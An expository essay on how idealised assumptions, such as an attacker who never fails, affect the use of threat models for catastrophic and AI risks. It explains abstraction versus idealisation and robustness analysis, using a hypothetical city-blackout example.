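# Idealised models in catastrophic-risk threat modelling: when they inform prediction

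## What is an idealised threat model, and what is it used for?

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, with what abilities, by what path and against what defences. The term is common in computer security. The glossary entry *threat modeling*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of something such as an application or a piece of data. Companies that develop advanced AI now use threat models for much larger harms. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), these models commonly describe the company's own products helping people to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or automating AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists threat modelling as one of two prominent methods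 for identifying the risks of general-purpose AI, alongside sorting risks into a taxonomy.

Changing one part of a threat model can change the advice that follows from it. In the biological weapons example in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), releasing a capable AI model for anyone to download looks dangerous if the attacker is a terrorist group, because the group gains a tool it would otherwise lack. A state's military will have such tools anyway, so if it is the attacker, open release might even be desirable, since defenders could use the model too.

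*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risks as risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. Existential risks are the subset from which humanity "would be unable to recover" (*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023).

Philosophers of science call the part of the world that a model represents its target. A threat model's target is the real situation, including the people who might attack and the defences in place. No model matches its target fully, and modellers often depart from the target on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives frictionless planes and "omniscient and fully rational agents" as standard examples. A modeller makes an idealised assumption when she describes the target as having a feature she knows it lacks. An idealised threat model contains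 at least one such assumption. Leaving a feature out without saying anything false about it, by contrast, is called abstraction.

### An attacker who never fails

Suppose an electricity company wants to know whether an intruder could black out its city. The intruder would have to steal an employee's password, use it to enter the office network, cross from there to the computers that run the grid, open the circuit breakers, and keep the engineers from closing them again for a day. A modeller can begin by assuming an attacker who never fails, so any attack leaves the whole city without power for a day. She can then assume an attacker who succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, the whole attack succeeds about one time in three.

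The infallible attacker and the fallible attacker are both idealisations, though the fallible one is milder. No real intruder always succeeds, and none has a success rate of exactly four in five at every step, because stealing a password and taking over a control room are not equally difficult.

Modellers often assume unlimited capability because they do not know the details, and the attacker who never fails is a small case of this. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) stipulates AI agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation to avoid having to forecast what future systems will be able to do. Modellers assume perfect rationality mainly for tractability, since they can work out what a flawless agent will do from its goals alone, while every kind of mistake would need its own theory. They often assume perfect coordination out of caution, because a defender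 who assumes a hostile group has no quarrels, leaks or misunderstandings will not be caught unprepared by a group that has few of them. These reasons overlap in practice, and a modeller who cites caution may partly mean that the realistic version was too hard to solve.

### Four uses of a threat model

How much a false assumption matters depends on what the model is for. A modeller may use it to show that a harm is possible, to explain the mechanism that would produce the harm, to set an upper bound on it, or to predict it. The same model can work well for one of these purposes and very badly for another.

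The least demanding use of an idealised model is to show that something is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Gelfert's view that exploratory models can suggest "how-possibly" explanations. One of his examples is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, which reproduces the way population growth speeds up and slows down but does not accurately describe any actual population. The model of an infallible attacker serves a similar purpose for the electricity company. It shows that the five steps together are enough to cause a blackout in the city, with no further barrier after the last step. It does not show that anyone can take those steps, because the modeller assumed that. If no link of any kind joins the office network to the control computers, nobody can cross from one to the other, and the assumption of perfect success hides this.

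Meta's safety framework relies on a possibility claim of this sort. In the passages reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta describes threat scenarios that would be "potentially sufficient" for a catastrophic outcome, and provides for further exercises to find out whether the outcome is realisable or whether barriers remain. The evaluation criticises Meta for not identifying the individual steps of each path more precisely. The criticism is fair, because nobody can check whether a step is missing until someone has listed the steps.

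To explain a mechanism, a model has to be right about what depends on what. On the philosopher Woodward's account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had been different. A model with an infallible attacker does this for some factors. In that model, cutting the link between the office network and the control computers prevents the blackout, however skilled the intruder, and halving the time for which an intruder can lock the engineers out halves the length of the blackout. But the model can't show the effect of other factors. Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails makes a password harder to steal, but an attacker who never fails steals it regardless, so the training appears to achieve nothing. In a model with a fallible attacker, if training cuts the success rate at the password step from four in five to two in five, the same number of attempts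 produces half as many blackouts.

Kovarik and colleagues make a related point with an imaginary example. Bob argues that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because it is pointing at the Moon's present position, and the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model that is far too crude to predict where the rocket will end up may still be good enough to test Bob's argument, but only if the Moon moves in the model. This kind of use doesn't always require numbers. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) maps routes to a disaster caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It claims that the map is useful even before anyone has filled in the probabilities, because it can help people decide which early events to watch for and where to intervene.

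An upper bound is a level of harm that the real case cannot exceed if the model's assumptions err only by overstating the danger. The infallible attacker is the better model for setting one. Real intruders who follow the same five steps can do no worse to the city, so the company can plan for one day without power as the worst outcome of this path. The fallible-attacker model gives an average of about eight hours without power per attempt, which is not an upper bound because a successful attack would still cause twenty-four.

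The word "only" in that definition matters because a single optimistic assumption can make the bound wrong. Suppose the modeller took the engineers' word that nobody could lock them out for longer than a day, and the true figure is a week. The bound would then be wrong even though the attacker in the model is as competent as an attacker can be. A correct bound can also be too loose to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two false models can mark the extremes between which the real case is supposed to lie. An attacker who always fails and one who always succeeds will enclose every real intruder, but the company already knew that the chance of a blackout is somewhere between zero and one.

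A prediction is a claim about what will happen in the target, with or without a probability. The model with an infallible attacker fails as a prediction because it implies that every attempt ends in a blackout, and a company that logs hundreds of failed intrusions a year knows that this is false. The model with a fallible attacker does better, but one in three is only the chance that an attempt causes a blackout, and it depends on four in five being the right success rate at each step. The model also leaves out how many people will try next year.

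Both versions provide a conditional projection, a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held. The IPCC (2018), the United Nations' panel on climate science, distinguishes climate projections from climate predictions because a projection depends on a scenario of future emissions, and therefore on assumptions about society and technology that "may or may not be realised". In the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast or prediction when someone labels it "most likely".

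Idealised threat models are further from prediction than emissions scenarios, which might come true. A modeller who assumes an infallible attacker knows in advance that no such attacker will exist, so she cannot get a forecast by deciding that the assumption is the most likely one. She has to show that the conclusion still holds, at least roughly, for attackers who sometimes fail. Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They distinguish it from the prediction that optimisation will in fact cause extinction, and from any estimate of how much optimisation that would take.

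### Why catastrophes resist testing

Modellers of ordinary threats can correct their models from experience, because bad assumptions lead to bad forecasts that they notice fairly soon. The electricity company can hire testers to attempt the break-in, count how many get past each step, and replace the guess of four in five with a measured rate. A bank that models card fraud has new cases to check its model against every day.

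Catastrophes have few or no past cases to study, and a clean record is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. Suppose a kind of catastrophe has not happened in eighty years. If its yearly chance were one in a thousand, the chance of eighty years without it would be about 92 per cent. If its yearly chance were one in a hundred, the chance would still be about 45 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower yearly chance by a factor of roughly two, which is little help in choosing between estimates that differ by a factor of ten. The calculation also holds only if the risk stayed constant for eighty years. A technology that is only a few years old has no long record to learn from.

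Kovarik and colleagues point out that nobody should empirically test the hypothesis of human extinction through AI unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect ways of gathering evidence typically involve building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if it is real.

The remaining evidence is about individual parts of the path to catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues write that, for risks that may come with future AI capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions and theoretical analysis. A laboratory study can show whether one step of a path is feasible, but the modeller still has to join the steps into a catastrophe, and the idealised assumptions she uses to do that are untested. Reassuring results are also weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk is not necessarily low just because a red team (a group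 of testers who play the attacker) finds none.

Acting on a threat model can also make it hard to test. Suppose the electricity company reads the blackout model, cuts the link to the control computers and then goes years without a blackout. Those years don't show whether the model was right, because cutting the link may have prevented an attack, or perhaps nobody would have attacked.

People responsible for preventing a catastrophe often cannot leave a question open, as an astronomer with an untestable model can, because waiting also has consequences. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends acting before the harm occurs, in line with ordinary principles of risk management.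 That seems right where the harm is irreversible, but it leaves open which untested model to act on. Because these models have no track record, a government or a company has to examine their assumptions and ask which are false and how much the conclusion depends on each.

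## How does idealisation differ from abstraction?

Some assumptions in a threat model are false and others are only incomplete, and anyone deciding how far to trust the model has to tell them apart. Idealisation misdescribes the target, while abstraction only leaves things out. Martin Jones gave one of the standard statements of this distinction in *Idealization and Abstraction* (2005). Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, quotes his description of abstraction as "a matter of complete silence" about the omitted features.

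Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, draws nearly the same distinction. In his account, idealising takes imagination, because the modeller pictures the target as different from how it is. He adds that nobody can avoid abstraction, because every description omits something, but a scientist could at least try never to idealise.

A model can both abstract and idealise, though not with respect to the same feature. Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest textbook model of natural selection, which follows a single gene through a population. The model describes the population only by how common each variant of the gene is. This is abstraction, because the real population does have those frequencies, along with many other properties. The model also assumes that the population is infinitely large and that there is no mutation, and these are idealisations.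 The blackout model does both too. The modeller abstracts from the intruder's nationality and motive by leaving them out, and idealises his skill by supposing that he never fails.

### The same threat described in two ways

The difference is easiest to see in pairs of sentences about the same feature.

| Feature | Abstract sentence | Idealised sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | The attackers communicate. | The attackers communicate instantly and without error. |
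| Skill | The intruder may steal a password. | The intruder steals a password every time he tries. |
| Motive | The group wants to cause a blackout. | The group wants nothing except to cause a blackout. |
| Defence | The engineers try to restore power. | The engineers start restoring power the moment it fails. |
| AI system | The system pursues a goal. | The system always picks the best available action for one fixed goal. |

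Each abstract sentence fits many possible cases and leaves open which one is real, whereas the idealised sentences fit no real case, or almost none. Not all of the idealised sentences exaggerate the danger. Assuming that engineers respond at once makes the city look safer than it is.

An abstract statement can still be false. "The attackers communicate", for example, is false of two people who break into the same company on the same night without knowing of each other. Adding detail also isn't the same as idealising, since "The attackers communicate by mobile phone" is more specific and may be accurate.

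### What a modeller can infer from each

Suppose every network route from outside to the control computers runs through one link, and the company has cut that link. Then no attacker can reach the control computers over the network. The argument leaves out how the attackers communicate, so it holds whether they use radios, send couriers or never speak to each other. The company still has to check that there is only one link. But if the premises are true of its network, the conclusion is too, and the company doesn't need a separate argument to apply the model's conclusion to the city.

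Suppose five teams plan to break into five substations. Four of them wait for word that the first team has started, and the guards need ten minutes from the first break-in to secure the remaining sites. A modeller who assumes instant and faultless communication will conclude that all five teams get in. The conclusion follows from her assumption, but the assumption is false of any real group, so she has not yet learned anything about real groups. The other four teams will probably get in if real messages take one minute, but not if they take half an hour. She needs a further argument, in this case evidence that the delays are short compared with ten minutes.

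Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, describes what such an argument might contain. His example is an economist who assumes that a country has no exports or imports. Mäki argues that this assumption can stand in for several other claims that may well be true, and that the economist isn't asserting that the country is cut off from trade. The economist may mean that the country's trade is too small to matter for the purpose at hand (negligibility), or that the model applies only to closed or nearly closed economies (applicability). The economist may also mean that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable (tractability), or that a later version of the model will drop it (an early step).

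For the substations, the negligibility claim is that messages arrive too quickly for the delay to matter. The applicability claim is that the result covers only groups whose messages arrive well within ten minutes. Evidence about attackers could support or refute both claims. The tractability and early-step claims are about the modeller's own work, so they can be true even if every real group would fail at four of the five sites. Keeping the calculation simple is therefore a reason to build a model that assumes perfect communication, but it isn't evidence that the model's results are correct.

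### Omissions that hide a false assumption

Godfrey-Smith points out that people use "leaving things out" both for not mentioning a feature and for imagining that it is absent. In mathematics, not mentioning a feature often amounts to treating it as absent. A physicist who writes an equation of motion with no friction term may say that she has only omitted friction, but the equation describes an object that moves without any.

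Costs disappear from threat models in the same way. Suppose a gang is thinking of blacking out the city for a ransom of $300,000 and has a one in three chance of success. A modeller who leaves out the cost of the attack might write

expected profit = chance of success × ransom = $100,000

and conclude that the gang will try. She may believe that she has taken no position on costs. But her equation makes profit equal to income, which is true only if the attack costs nothing. If the gang would have to spend $150,000 on preparation, it would expect to lose $50,000.

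To abstract from the cost properly, she could have reported only the expected income and drawn no conclusion about whether the attack pays. Or she could have kept the cost in the equation as an unknown, *c*, so that the expected profit is $100,000 − *c* and the attack pays only if *c* is below $100,000. Both results are weaker than the original one but true given the ransom and the odds.

Mäki finds a famous case of this in the economist John Stuart Mill. In 1836 Mill wrote that political economy treats people solely as beings who desire wealth, apart from a dislike of work and a taste for present luxuries, and makes "entire abstraction" of every other passion or motive. In Mäki's reading, the theory implicitly gives those other motives zero strength, which is idealisation in the usual terminology, although Mill called it abstraction. Mill's defence was that the desire for wealth dominates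 in economic life, which is a negligibility claim, and he didn't extend the theory to conduct in which wealth is not even the main object. A threat modeller who describes terrorists purely as people who want to kill as many as possible sets their fear of capture and their wish for public sympathy to zero, so she needs a similar defence.

Nicholaos Jones (2008), in *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?*, argues that abstraction differs from idealisation only if a modeller can omit a property without representing the object as lacking it. Suppose an object has a temperature of 300 kelvin and a model leaves its temperature out. If that omission meant that the object in the model had some temperature other than 300 kelvin, the model would misdescribe the object. The same would be true of every other omission, so all abstraction would be idealisation. Jones warns that ordinary language obscures the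 difference, and this happens in threat modelling too. "There are no quarrels in the model" can mean that the modeller took no position on whether the attackers quarrel, or that the attackers in the model never do.

To find out which she meant, we can ask whether the result would change if quarrels were frequent. A conclusion that follows from premises that don't mention quarrels can't depend on how many there are, so if the result changes, the modeller was assuming harmony. Mäki observes that stated idealisations are fairly transparent compared with the many unstated omissions in any model. By that standard, a modeller who writes "assume an attacker who never fails" has made her work easier to check than one who never mentions failure.

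### What the modeller knows

Arnon Levy, another philosopher of science, accepts the core of the distinction but thinks earlier versions tied abstraction too closely to truth. He treats abstractness as a matter of degree, so the less detailed of two descriptions of the same thing is the more abstract, whether or not it is true. "The attackers communicate without error" is more abstract than "the attackers communicate without error over encrypted radio", although both are false. A short threat scenario therefore isn't necessarily a cautious one, because a single page with almost no detail can consist mostly of idealisations.

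On Levy's account, idealisation differs from error because it depends on what the modeller knows and intends. Martin Jones had denied that an idealisation must be deliberate. The modeller in the earlier example made a mistake when she took the engineers' word that nobody could lock them out for longer than a day, since the true figure was a week. If she had known about the week and written "one day" to keep the calculation short, the same number would have been an idealisation. Her upper bound would be wrong in both cases, but in the second she would know where it was weak and could tell the company.

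Mäki also insists that idealisations are neither errors nor lies, and adds that they are not hypotheses. A scientist drops a hypothesis when she discovers that it is false, but she knows from the start that an idealisation is false. Mäki allows both a wide and a narrow sense of the word, and the narrow sense covers only assumptions of some extreme perfection, such as zero friction or an infinite population. The assumption that the intruder succeeds four times in five would count as an idealisation only in the wide sense.

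If knowledge separates idealisation from error, some assumptions about future technology can't yet be classed as either. For example, a modeller may not know whether an AI system could persuade any guard to open any door. If she assumes that it could, she is guessing, and it would be misleading to defend her assumption as a deliberate simplification.

An assumption can also come to be taken as fact as it passes between people. An analyst writes "assume that the group coordinates perfectly" because she can't model its disputes. An official summarises her work for a minister and leaves out the word "assume". The minister then wrongly believes that the group coordinates perfectly, although the analyst made no mistake.

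### Weisberg's three kinds of idealisation

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg sorts idealisations by modellers' reasons for distorting their targets. He complains that decades of writing on idealisation have produced little agreement about what it is.

In Galilean idealisation, the modeller simplifies to get an answer because she can't yet solve the realistic problem. She expects to remove the distortion when data, methods or computers improve. For example, the electricity company's modeller might give every step a success rate of four in five until testers have measured the real rates.

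In minimalist idealisation, the modeller keeps only the factors that make the main difference to the outcome. She doesn't plan to add the others later, because they would clutter the explanation without improving it. A model of the blackout that contains only the link, the intruder and the control computers might be an example. Minimalist idealisation is the closest of the three kinds to abstraction and is easily mistaken for it, because modellers usually remove a minor factor by setting it to zero.

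Multiple-models idealisation means building several models that contradict one another, because no single model serves every purpose. One model of the gang might have a perfectly informed leader who commands everyone, and another might have members who act alone and know very little. They can't both be right, but the company might use one to plan its defences and the other to estimate how often attacks are likely to happen.

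Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that each kind of idealisation has its own justification, so defending one kind in a threat model doesn't automatically justify another. Suppose a modeller assumes that all attackers are equally skilled. If she does so because she can't yet handle varied skill, her conclusions are provisional and she should eventually provide a better model. If her reason is that skill makes no difference to the mechanism, she should provide evidence of that now.

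Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that Weisberg's minimalist category is too minimal, and that his multiple-models category mischaracterises ensemble modelling, in which scientists use a set of models together. Mäki regards minimal modelling as a function that an idealisation can serve rather than as a separate kind of idealisation. His view seems to fit threat models better, because the same assumption often serves several functions. A modeller may assume that an attacker never fails because this simplifies the mathematics, keep the assumption because it makes the mechanism clear, and then discover that it also gives an upper bound.

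### Abstraction as extraction

Demetris Portides argues that modellers extract a few features of the target and build the model from those. He rejects the view of abstraction presented so far, in which the modeller starts with the whole target and takes things away. He regards abstraction and idealisation as two ways of using the same mental capacity, selective attention, and doubts that the truth or falsity of the resulting descriptions is enough to distinguish them. A physicist who attends to a few features of a pendulum arrives at the simple textbook oscillator, and attending to more of them gives an oscillator whose swings die down.

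Physicists already know what the simple pendulum model leaves out, such as air resistance. Portides notes that this is unusual, and that in a less familiar field modellers have to discover the effects of what they have ignored. Threat modellers are nearly always in that position, because nobody has a full list of the features of an attack that has never happened, and so nobody can subtract features from it. The subtraction picture is falsely reassuring here because it implies that modellers could say what is missing.

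Sánchez-Dorado gives a historical example of abstraction that involves more than omission. In the 1950s the oceanographer Marie Tharp mapped the floor of the Atlantic from depth soundings ships had taken along their routes. She left out the water and most of the data, but she also joined separate soundings into mountain profiles and filled the gaps between routes with what she and her colleagues called educated guesses. The map showed a rift valley running along an undersea ridge and helped geologists accept that the continents move. Stuart and Kozlov (2024), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, call scientific work that creates something in this way "generative" abstraction, as opposed to "subtractive".

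Threat modellers do something similar when they join separate weaknesses into a path. The electricity company may have records of stolen passwords, badly protected network links and breakers that opened by accident, but no record of one intruder exploiting all of these in order. The modeller added the connections that lead from the password to the blackout, which is more than leaving details out of the records. She may have got a connection wrong even if every weakness on her list is real.

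### The objection that the line cannot be drawn

Tharp's map also shows how omission can lead to idealisation. Because she left out the water, she had to draw the seabed as it would look from the air, with shadows, although no sunlight reaches it. She also exaggerated the vertical scale forty times, because the ridge would almost have disappeared at true scale. Sánchez-Dorado takes this as evidence that omission and idealisation are hard to separate, and cites Collin Rice's point that leaving out one feature usually distorts others. For instance, a biologist who leaves out an organism's environment misrepresents how its genes contribute to its development.

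The political philosopher Charles Mills attacked "ideal theory", which approaches justice through idealised assumptions, and called for more attention to oppression based on race, gender and class. His argument depended on distinguishing idealisations, which add false assumptions and which he considered unacceptable, from abstractions, which leave out details but can still describe a society well.

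Leif Hancox-Li replied to Mills in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2017) with a dilemma, using formal models of injustice as evidence. Mills could count an omission as abstraction when it does no harm to the model's purpose, and as idealisation when it removes something important. The same omission could then be either, depending on what the modeller wants to find out. If Mills instead drops the reference to purposes, every model in political theory contains idealisations, including the kind of model he would prefer. Hancox-Li agrees with Mills that theorists should pay more attention to oppression, and offers three other reasons for it.

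Favara, in *Abstraction and Idealization*, calls the distinction between abstraction and idealisation "worthless and counterproductive" and wants political theorists to give it up. Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, suspects that Mills's notion of abstraction without idealisation takes too little account of actual relations of power, which influence whose experiences and interests people think count. Something like this could easily happen in a threat model if the electricity company's managers write it themselves, since they may treat an understaffed night shift as a detail.

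In *Abstract and Complete*, Elliott-Graves (2012) partly defends abstraction against the charge that it always misrepresents. She separates two notions of abstraction that people often confuse. On the first, the products of abstraction are not concrete things, and on the second, abstraction is omission. The first notion is open to the charge, but she argues that the second withstands it better.

Hancox-Li is right that the distinction can't sort whole models into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Godfrey-Smith had already conceded that any idealisation makes a description as a whole literally untrue, and nearly every useful model contains some. One exception he cites is the Price equation, a very general formula for evolutionary change, which he treats as a literal description with no idealisation. But the equation's fitness values record how well organisms actually did, and they hold for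 a single generation, so forecasting later generations would require further assumptions.

Whether an omission matters depends on the modeller's purpose, but this weakens the distinction between abstraction and idealisation less than it first appears to. Leaving out how the attackers communicate makes no difference if the question is whether cutting the link will keep them off the control computers, but it makes a large difference if the question is whether the police will intercept their messages. The modeller chooses the question, but she can then be right or wrong about whether the omission affects the answer. The idealisation that the attackers communicate instantly and without error is false whichever question she asks.

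The distinction between idealisation and abstraction still works for one assumption and one conclusion at a time. If the conclusion depends on an assumption the modeller knows is false, she needs an argument that the conclusion holds anyway. Philosophers disagree about the form this argument should take. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think she can check an idealisation without fully reversing it. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, doubts that anyone can separate the contributions of a model's accurate and inaccurate parts.

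## When does a result survive the removal of its false assumptions?

Transfer means carrying a conclusion over from a model to its target. A modeller can defend it by showing that a false assumption makes little difference to the conclusion, or that models with quite different false assumptions give the same result. She can also replace the false assumption with a more realistic one and work out the result again, which philosophers call de-idealisation. Each defence works only for some conclusions.

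### What the false assumption is supposed to mean

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and need not worry if its assumptions are unrealistic. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption, which Musgrave called negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions. Mäki's list of what an idealisation can stand for, described in the previous section, builds on these types. Mäki calls domain assumptions "applicability claims" and heuristic assumptions "early steps".

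If the assumption that intruders never fail is a domain assumption, the result applies only to such intruders, so it is safe but useless because none exist. If it is a heuristic assumption, the modeller can't apply the result to the city until she has taken the next step. The result could support a forecast about real intruders only if the assumption is a negligibility assumption, and for that she has to show that real intruders fail too rarely to change the result.

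Musgrave also conjectured that an assumption can change from one type to another under criticism without anyone noticing. Suppose an analyst tells the electricity company that intruders' failures are too rare to matter, and the company's testers then show that failures are common. The analyst answers that her model was only meant to cover the most skilled intruders. When the testers show that skilled intruders fail too, she calls the model a first approximation. Her forecast has stayed the same, although she has now withdrawn every reason for believing it.

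Changing the type of an assumption can also be good science. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, repeats Musgrave's example of Newton, who at first neglected the planets' pull on one another because it was so small. Once astronomers had made more refined observations, he treated the same assumption as a first step. Unlike the analyst, he then did the extra work this required, developing a theory of how planets disturb each other's orbits.

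Friedman's own test was successful prediction. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, reads Friedman's essay as more concerned with truth than its reputation suggests. Friedman asked why an economist may ignore the colour of businessmen's eyes but not the size of their costs. He answered that costs affect businessmen's behaviour more, and that economists can find this out only by comparing predictions that take a factor into account with predictions that don't. On Mäki's reading, successful predictions are indirect evidence that the assumptions are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.

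This test is rarely possible for catastrophes, and even when there are outcomes to check against, a correct prediction can follow from absurd premises. In an example Caamaño Alegre quotes from the economist Tony Lawson, all polar bears eat snow and all snow-eaters are white, so all polar bears are white. The conclusion may be true, but the premises don't explain why polar bears are white, and anyone who used them to predict the colour of a snow-eating dog could easily be wrong.

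### Adequate for which purpose?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, so success at one task doesn't automatically count in its favour at another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) gives an example from climate science. When scientists estimated future warming, they gave less weight or none to some of the models in CMIP6, an international comparison project, but they kept using those models to estimate some other variables.

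The same thing happens with single assumptions. Caamaño Alegre describes one of Mäki's favourite examples, von Thünen's model of farming around an isolated city. Von Thünen assumed that the land was equally fertile everywhere, that the climate didn't vary and that there was no trade with other places. These assumptions let him isolate how distance from the market, and the transport costs that come with it, affect how farmers use their land. The model's conclusion that distance matters, and why, can hold for a real city with a river and a mountain range, even though nobody could use the model to draw an accurate map of the farms there. By contrast, Mäki points out that an economist who studies the market for used cars shouldn't assume that buyers and sellers have the same information, because the difference in what they know is an important part of how that market works.

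The electricity company can use the model of an infallible intruder to check that cutting the only link to the control computers closes off that path, but not to choose which of two paths to guard. Suppose one path has five steps and the other has 32. An infallible intruder completes both, so they rank equally in the model. If the intruder instead has an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, he completes the shorter path 59 per cent of the time and the longer one about 3 per cent. A company that relied on the equal ranking could spend half its budget guarding the wrong path.

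Adequacy is often hard to judge. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists several obstacles, including too few observations of the target and models too opaque for anyone to see how they produce their results. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, draws on research on microbes to suggest that adequacy for purpose may not be a good test when some people generate the data and others use it. Her subject is models of data, but threat models also pass between people. An analyst who writes a threat model for engineers can't easily check whether it is adequate for a different use by a minister she has never met.

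### How close is close enough?

An assumption of perfection is an extreme case, and modellers often defend it by saying that the real case is close to the extreme. The two-path example suggests why this may not be enough. Suppose an attack needs 32 independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*. The chance *P* that the whole attack succeeds is

*P* = *p*³²

which gives the following values.

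| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 |

*P* is continuous at *p* = 1, so we can bring *P* as close to 1 as we like by taking *p* close enough to 1. But continuity guarantees only that some margin exists, and the margin may be tiny. For small failure rates, *P* is approximately 1 − 32(1 − *p*), so each percentage point of failure at every step initially lowers the overall chance of success by about 32 percentage points. To keep *P* above 95 per cent, the attacker would have to fail at each step less than about once in 625 attempts. An attacker who succeeds nine times in ten at each step is very good by most standards, but would very likely fail overall.

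The number of steps matters as much as the failure rate. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and treating the attacker as perfect introduces little error. With 32 steps, the same failure rate lowers the chance of success to 72 per cent. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) point out in *Deidealization* that factors small enough to neglect one at a time may make a difference when added together. A modeller who correctly finds that failure is rare at each step can therefore still greatly overestimate the attack's chance of success.

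Here the modeller at least has a formula for the size of her error. Knuuttila and Morgan report that Lawrence Sklar, a philosopher of physics, calls an idealisation controllable when scientists can work out from theory how, and by how much, the real case will differ from the idealised one. The assumption of a perfect attacker is controllable in this sense as long as the formula is right. In some models of coordination, however, the result changes abruptly as soon as communication is less than perfect, so the idealised result can be far off even when communication is almost perfect.

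Some conclusions hold even when *p* is far from 1, although the forecast does not. Adding another independent step never helps the attacker, whatever his skill, and removing his only route stops him completely. The first conclusion is about the direction of an effect, and the second is about what the attack requires.

### When different models agree

If a modeller can't make her assumptions true, she can vary them and see whether the result changes. This is called robustness analysis, and the biologist Richard Levins proposed it in 1966 for models of animal and plant populations. As Rice recounts, Levins thought that if several models with different simplifications lead to similar results, the result depends relatively little on the details of any one model. It would depend instead on what the models share, which he hoped would be the essentials.

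Michael Weisberg later described how to get from such an agreement to a claim about the world. The modeller looks for a mathematical structure that all the models share and that produces the result in each of them, then interprets it as a causal structure that real systems might have. She can then conclude that if a system has this causal structure and nothing interferes, the result will tend to follow. To apply this to the city, she still needs evidence that the city has the structure.

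Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree because they share an error. If at least one model in a set were true, any result common to all of them would also be true. But idealised models are all false, so their agreement does not guarantee that the result is true, and may instead come from an assumption that every modeller made without thinking about it.

This can easily happen with the 32-step attack. Suppose three analysts model it. The first gives every step a success rate of 0.9. The second treats half the steps as easy and half as hard, with rates of 0.98 and 0.82. The third draws a separate rate for each step at random, with an average of 0.9. All three find that about 3 per cent of attacks succeed, and the company is pleased that three separate analyses agree so closely.

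All three analysts assumed that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that nine intruders in ten are skilled enough to pass every step, and the tenth can't pass any. The average success rate at each step is still 0.9, but 90 per cent of attacks succeed. The analysts varied a different assumption, which they were worried about, but the result depended on independence. Several analysts are likely to share the independence assumption because it lets them simply multiply the success rates of the steps.

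Robustness analysis is still useful despite Orzack and Sober's objection. If the three analysts had disagreed, the company would have learned that the result was fragile. Since they agreed, the company knows that the result doesn't depend on the assumptions that differ between their models. To learn more, it should identify the assumptions the models share and pay someone to build a model without them.

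### Correcting assumptions one at a time

The philosopher Leszek Nowak was optimistic about de-idealisation. According to Knuuttila and Morgan, he thought that scientists begin with an idealised law and remove its false conditions step by step, until those that remain cause only small deviations that they can treat as an approximation. If this were generally possible, modellers could gradually turn an idealised threat model into a forecast.

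Economists have sometimes managed to check a result by removing a false assumption behind it. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, describes one case. In 1957 Robert Solow published a measure of productivity growth, which nobody can observe directly. To infer it from available figures, he assumed perfect competition, in which the price of a product equals the cost of making one more unit. By this measure, American productivity seemed to grow faster in booms and more slowly in recessions. In the 1980s the economist Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition and found that Solow's measure did not separate productivity from the mark-up that firms add to their costs. The apparent link between productivity growth and the business cycle therefore came at least partly from the false assumption.

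To get this result, Hall himself had to assume that productivity growth is constant apart from random variation. Roeger removed that assumption in 1995 by combining two versions of Solow's measure so that productivity growth cancelled out. In theory the two versions should have given the same answer, but they didn't, and Roeger could explain more than 90 per cent of the difference with mark-ups. Both economists still assumed that costs rise in proportion to output. Hindriks calls assumptions of this kind tractability assumptions, and regards finding ways to relax them as an important source of progress in economics.

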